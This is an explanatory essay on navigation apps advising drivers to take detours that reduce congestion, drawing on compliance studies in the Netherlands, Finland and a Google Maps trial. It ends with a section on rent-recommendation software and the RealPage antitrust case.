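Navigation apps advise drivers who face a daily conflict between their own interest and the group's. Suppose 60 drivers choose between two roads. The country road always takes 60 minutes, while the main road takes one minute for every driver who uses it. If all 60 take the main road, each trip takes 60 minutes. If half take the country road, the main road takes 30 minutes and the average trip falls to 45. But any one driver on the country road could then save 29 minutes by switching back.

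Advice to take the country road is group-serving, because it saves the other drivers more time than the advised driver loses. Unlike in the public goods game, the group does not benefit if everyone cooperates, because trips would again take 60 minutes if all 60 drivers took the country road. An adviser therefore has to choose who takes it each day, and can be fair by having drivers take turns.

Transport researchers call this social routing. The possible savings on real roads are much smaller than in the example. *Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice* calculates that total travel time on a large real network would fall by 3.6% if everyone complied, or about a minute on a 30-minute trip. Achieving half of that saving would require about 30% of travellers to be willing to take a detour. When fewer people comply, those who do must take longer detours.

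Actual compliance in one small experiment was close to that 30%. Commuters in Enschede, in the Netherlands, received route advice on their phones before driving to work. On two days a week, the advice was to take a slower route to reduce congestion, and *Achieving social routing via navigation apps* (Vosough and Roncoli, 2024) reports a compliance rate of 31%. On the other days, the advice was to take the usual route, and drivers did so 88% of the time.

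Commuters' choices matched self-serving advice almost three times as often as group-serving advice. These match rates don't show how much the advice changed their choices, because most commuters take their usual route without any advice, and the experiment had no days without advice to provide a baseline.

It does allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of advice. When the app recommended the usual route, drivers took a different one on at most 12% of days. The request therefore made them at least 19 percentage points more likely to take the detour than advice to drive as usual did. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only about two dozen commuters, but they gave up their own time on real trips to work.

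### The size of the detour

Drivers say they will make much larger sacrifices than they actually make. Vosough and Roncoli asked 66 drivers in Helsinki and Amsterdam to imagine a 20-minute trip and state the longest detour they would accept for a social goal. In every version of the question, at least 93% said they would accept some detour. Then 36 of them used a navigation app that showed the fastest route alongside a slower one that avoided residential areas or school zones. They chose the slower route 47% of the time in Helsinki and 62% in Amsterdam, though the Amsterdam figure comes from only eight drivers and 29 trips.

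Part of the gap exists because the survey counted anyone who would accept even two extra minutes. Vosough and Roncoli found that on real trips where the slower route added at most 10% to the travel time, compliance was 57% for avoiding residential areas and 60% for avoiding school zones. Both figures are higher than the overall rate but far below what drivers had said they would do.

Drivers were also somewhat more likely to accept shorter detours, though they did not refuse every long one. In Helsinki, the slower route took an average of 4.6 minutes longer than the fastest one. The average difference was 3.7 minutes on trips where drivers chose the slower route, which implies an average of about 5.4 minutes on trips where they refused it.

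Earlier studies differ on how quickly compliance falls as detours get longer. Vosough and Roncoli describe a survey by Mariotte and colleagues (2021) in which 80% of drivers said they would accept a route 10% longer than the fastest, but acceptance dropped sharply once the route was more than 30% longer. In an experiment by Ringhand and Vollrath (2018), compliance with advice to avoid a traffic light by taking another road dropped from 60% when that road took no longer to 20% when it took longer by the full duration of the red light. By contrast, in data on real driving in the United States, compliance with advice to switch routes was 42% when the difference in travel time was small and 39% when it was large.

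Drivers on real roads may not notice a few extra minutes, or may not believe the estimate. In Enschede, where detours took two to seven minutes, only 3 of 13 drivers gave the lost time as their main reason for refusing. Others doubted that their choice would affect traffic, saw no congestion on their usual route or expected the detour to be busy too. Such doubts would make even a generous driver refuse, because taking the detour would seem to benefit nobody.

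Vosough and Roncoli had no comparison group of drivers who saw both routes in the app without being asked to take the slower one, so some who took it may simply have preferred quieter streets. The request also benefited residents and schoolchildren, who were not choosing a route. Drivers as a group may have lost time, so these results concern generosity towards outsiders at least as much as cooperation among drivers.

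### How to ask drivers for a sacrifice

In the survey, Vosough and Roncoli compared several ways of asking drivers to avoid residential areas. The table shows the longest detour drivers said they would accept on the imagined 20-minute trip. It excludes the few who would accept no detour.

| Message | Up to 2 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the city only | 50% | 42% | 6% |
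| Also, 50% of other drivers comply | 36% | 53% | 8% |
| Also, 90% of other drivers comply | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Also, a €1 payment | 15% | 50% | 33% |

When the only reason given was the benefit to the city, 48% were willing to drive at least five minutes longer. This rose to 65% when they read that 90% of other drivers complied, and to 83% when they were offered €1. Reading that 50% complied had no reliable effect once Vosough and Roncoli accounted for other differences. This pattern fits conditional cooperation.

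The payment worked best, but €1 for a five-minute detour is equivalent to €12 an hour, so some drivers would gain by taking the detour. With a large enough payment, the advice is no longer group-serving in the sense of requiring a personal sacrifice.

Vosough and Roncoli did not test payments or messages about other drivers on real trips, which is a serious gap because explanations that work in surveys may fail on the road. In an experiment in Enschede, some commuters received only a recommended route, while others also read why the detour would help. The explanation made people more willing to comply in an accompanying survey, but not detectably more likely to take the detour. A cooperative social value orientation likewise predicted stated willingness but not whether people took the detour. However, the road trial had so few drivers that it could easily have missed a moderate effect of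 either factor.

### Advice to thousands of drivers

A much larger trial in Amsterdam shows how hard it is to measure compliance when people use an app as they please. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, 2017) evaluates an app that almost 20,000 people used at least once in 2015. To spread out traffic, the app recommended routes to some users that took up to three minutes longer than the fastest one.

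Drivers followed the route advice on about half of the trips that Wilmink and colleagues could evaluate. They followed it exactly on about a fifth of trips. On the other trips counted as compliant, they briefly left the recommended route but still passed the main decision points.

That figure of one half is a match rate, and it combines advice that required a sacrifice with advice that did not, since the recommended route was probably often the fastest. Users could also choose from up to three routes before setting off, which let them reject any they disliked. Wilmink and colleagues did not know which routes drivers had originally planned to take, so they could not tell how many had changed their route because of the app.

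The trips the researchers evaluated were also unusual. They could judge compliance only when drivers kept the navigation on, and on about 88% of trips people used the app only for planning. Drivers who leave the navigation on may be more open to its advice, or less familiar with the roads. The app had no measurable effect on traffic, because even thousands of users made up too small a share of all drivers.

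Google had enough users to detect such an effect. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten US cities. Researchers picked about 100 often-congested road segments in each city. On some days, Google Maps steered drivers away from these segments and onto routes with similar travel times. On other days, it gave its usual recommendations as a baseline.

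Fewer than 2% of trips received a different recommendation, but speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic. Some drivers must therefore have followed the new routes. Arora and Kreidieh do not give a compliance rate or say whether drivers knew that the app was trying to reduce congestion.

The experiment is good evidence that advising a small number of people can benefit a much larger group, but weak evidence that people will make sacrifices, because the alternative routes took about as long as the original ones. Drivers in Enschede, who knew that the detour would take longer, refused more than two thirds of the requests. An adviser may achieve more by looking for ways people can help others with little inconvenience than by asking them to make sacrifices.

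### When the group is not the public

Advice can serve a group and still harm people outside it. Suppose two landlords compete for the same tenants. If both charge high rents, each earns 5,000 euros. If one undercuts the other, the cheaper landlord fills more flats and earns 7,000, while the other earns 1,000. If both charge low rents, each earns 2,000. Aharon and colleagues used these payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma, and "cooperating" here means keeping rents high. Advice to cooperate is group-serving for the landlords, but it leaves the tenants paying higher rents.

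In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents. They alleged that competing landlords gave the company confidential data and that its recommendations reduced competition between them. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement, under which RealPage would stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

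The software is an adviser rather than a delegate because landlords can reject its recommendations, but its advice can still do harm. In the model by Shaki and colleagues, a provider that advises players on both sides of a prisoner's dilemma can earn its clients the most by telling all of them to cooperate. A provider that advises competing landlords could have the same reason to recommend high rents, especially since landlords set rents repeatedly and can respond to a rival who undercuts them.

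The share of recommended rents that landlords accept is only a match rate, so it would not measure how much the software changes prices. It could even understate the effect. A landlord who rejected a recommended increase of 100 euros but still raised the rent by 60 would count as refusing the advice, even though the advice may have increased the tenant's rent. A better test would compare rents in similar buildings with and without the software, and check whether rents rise more where competing landlords also use it.
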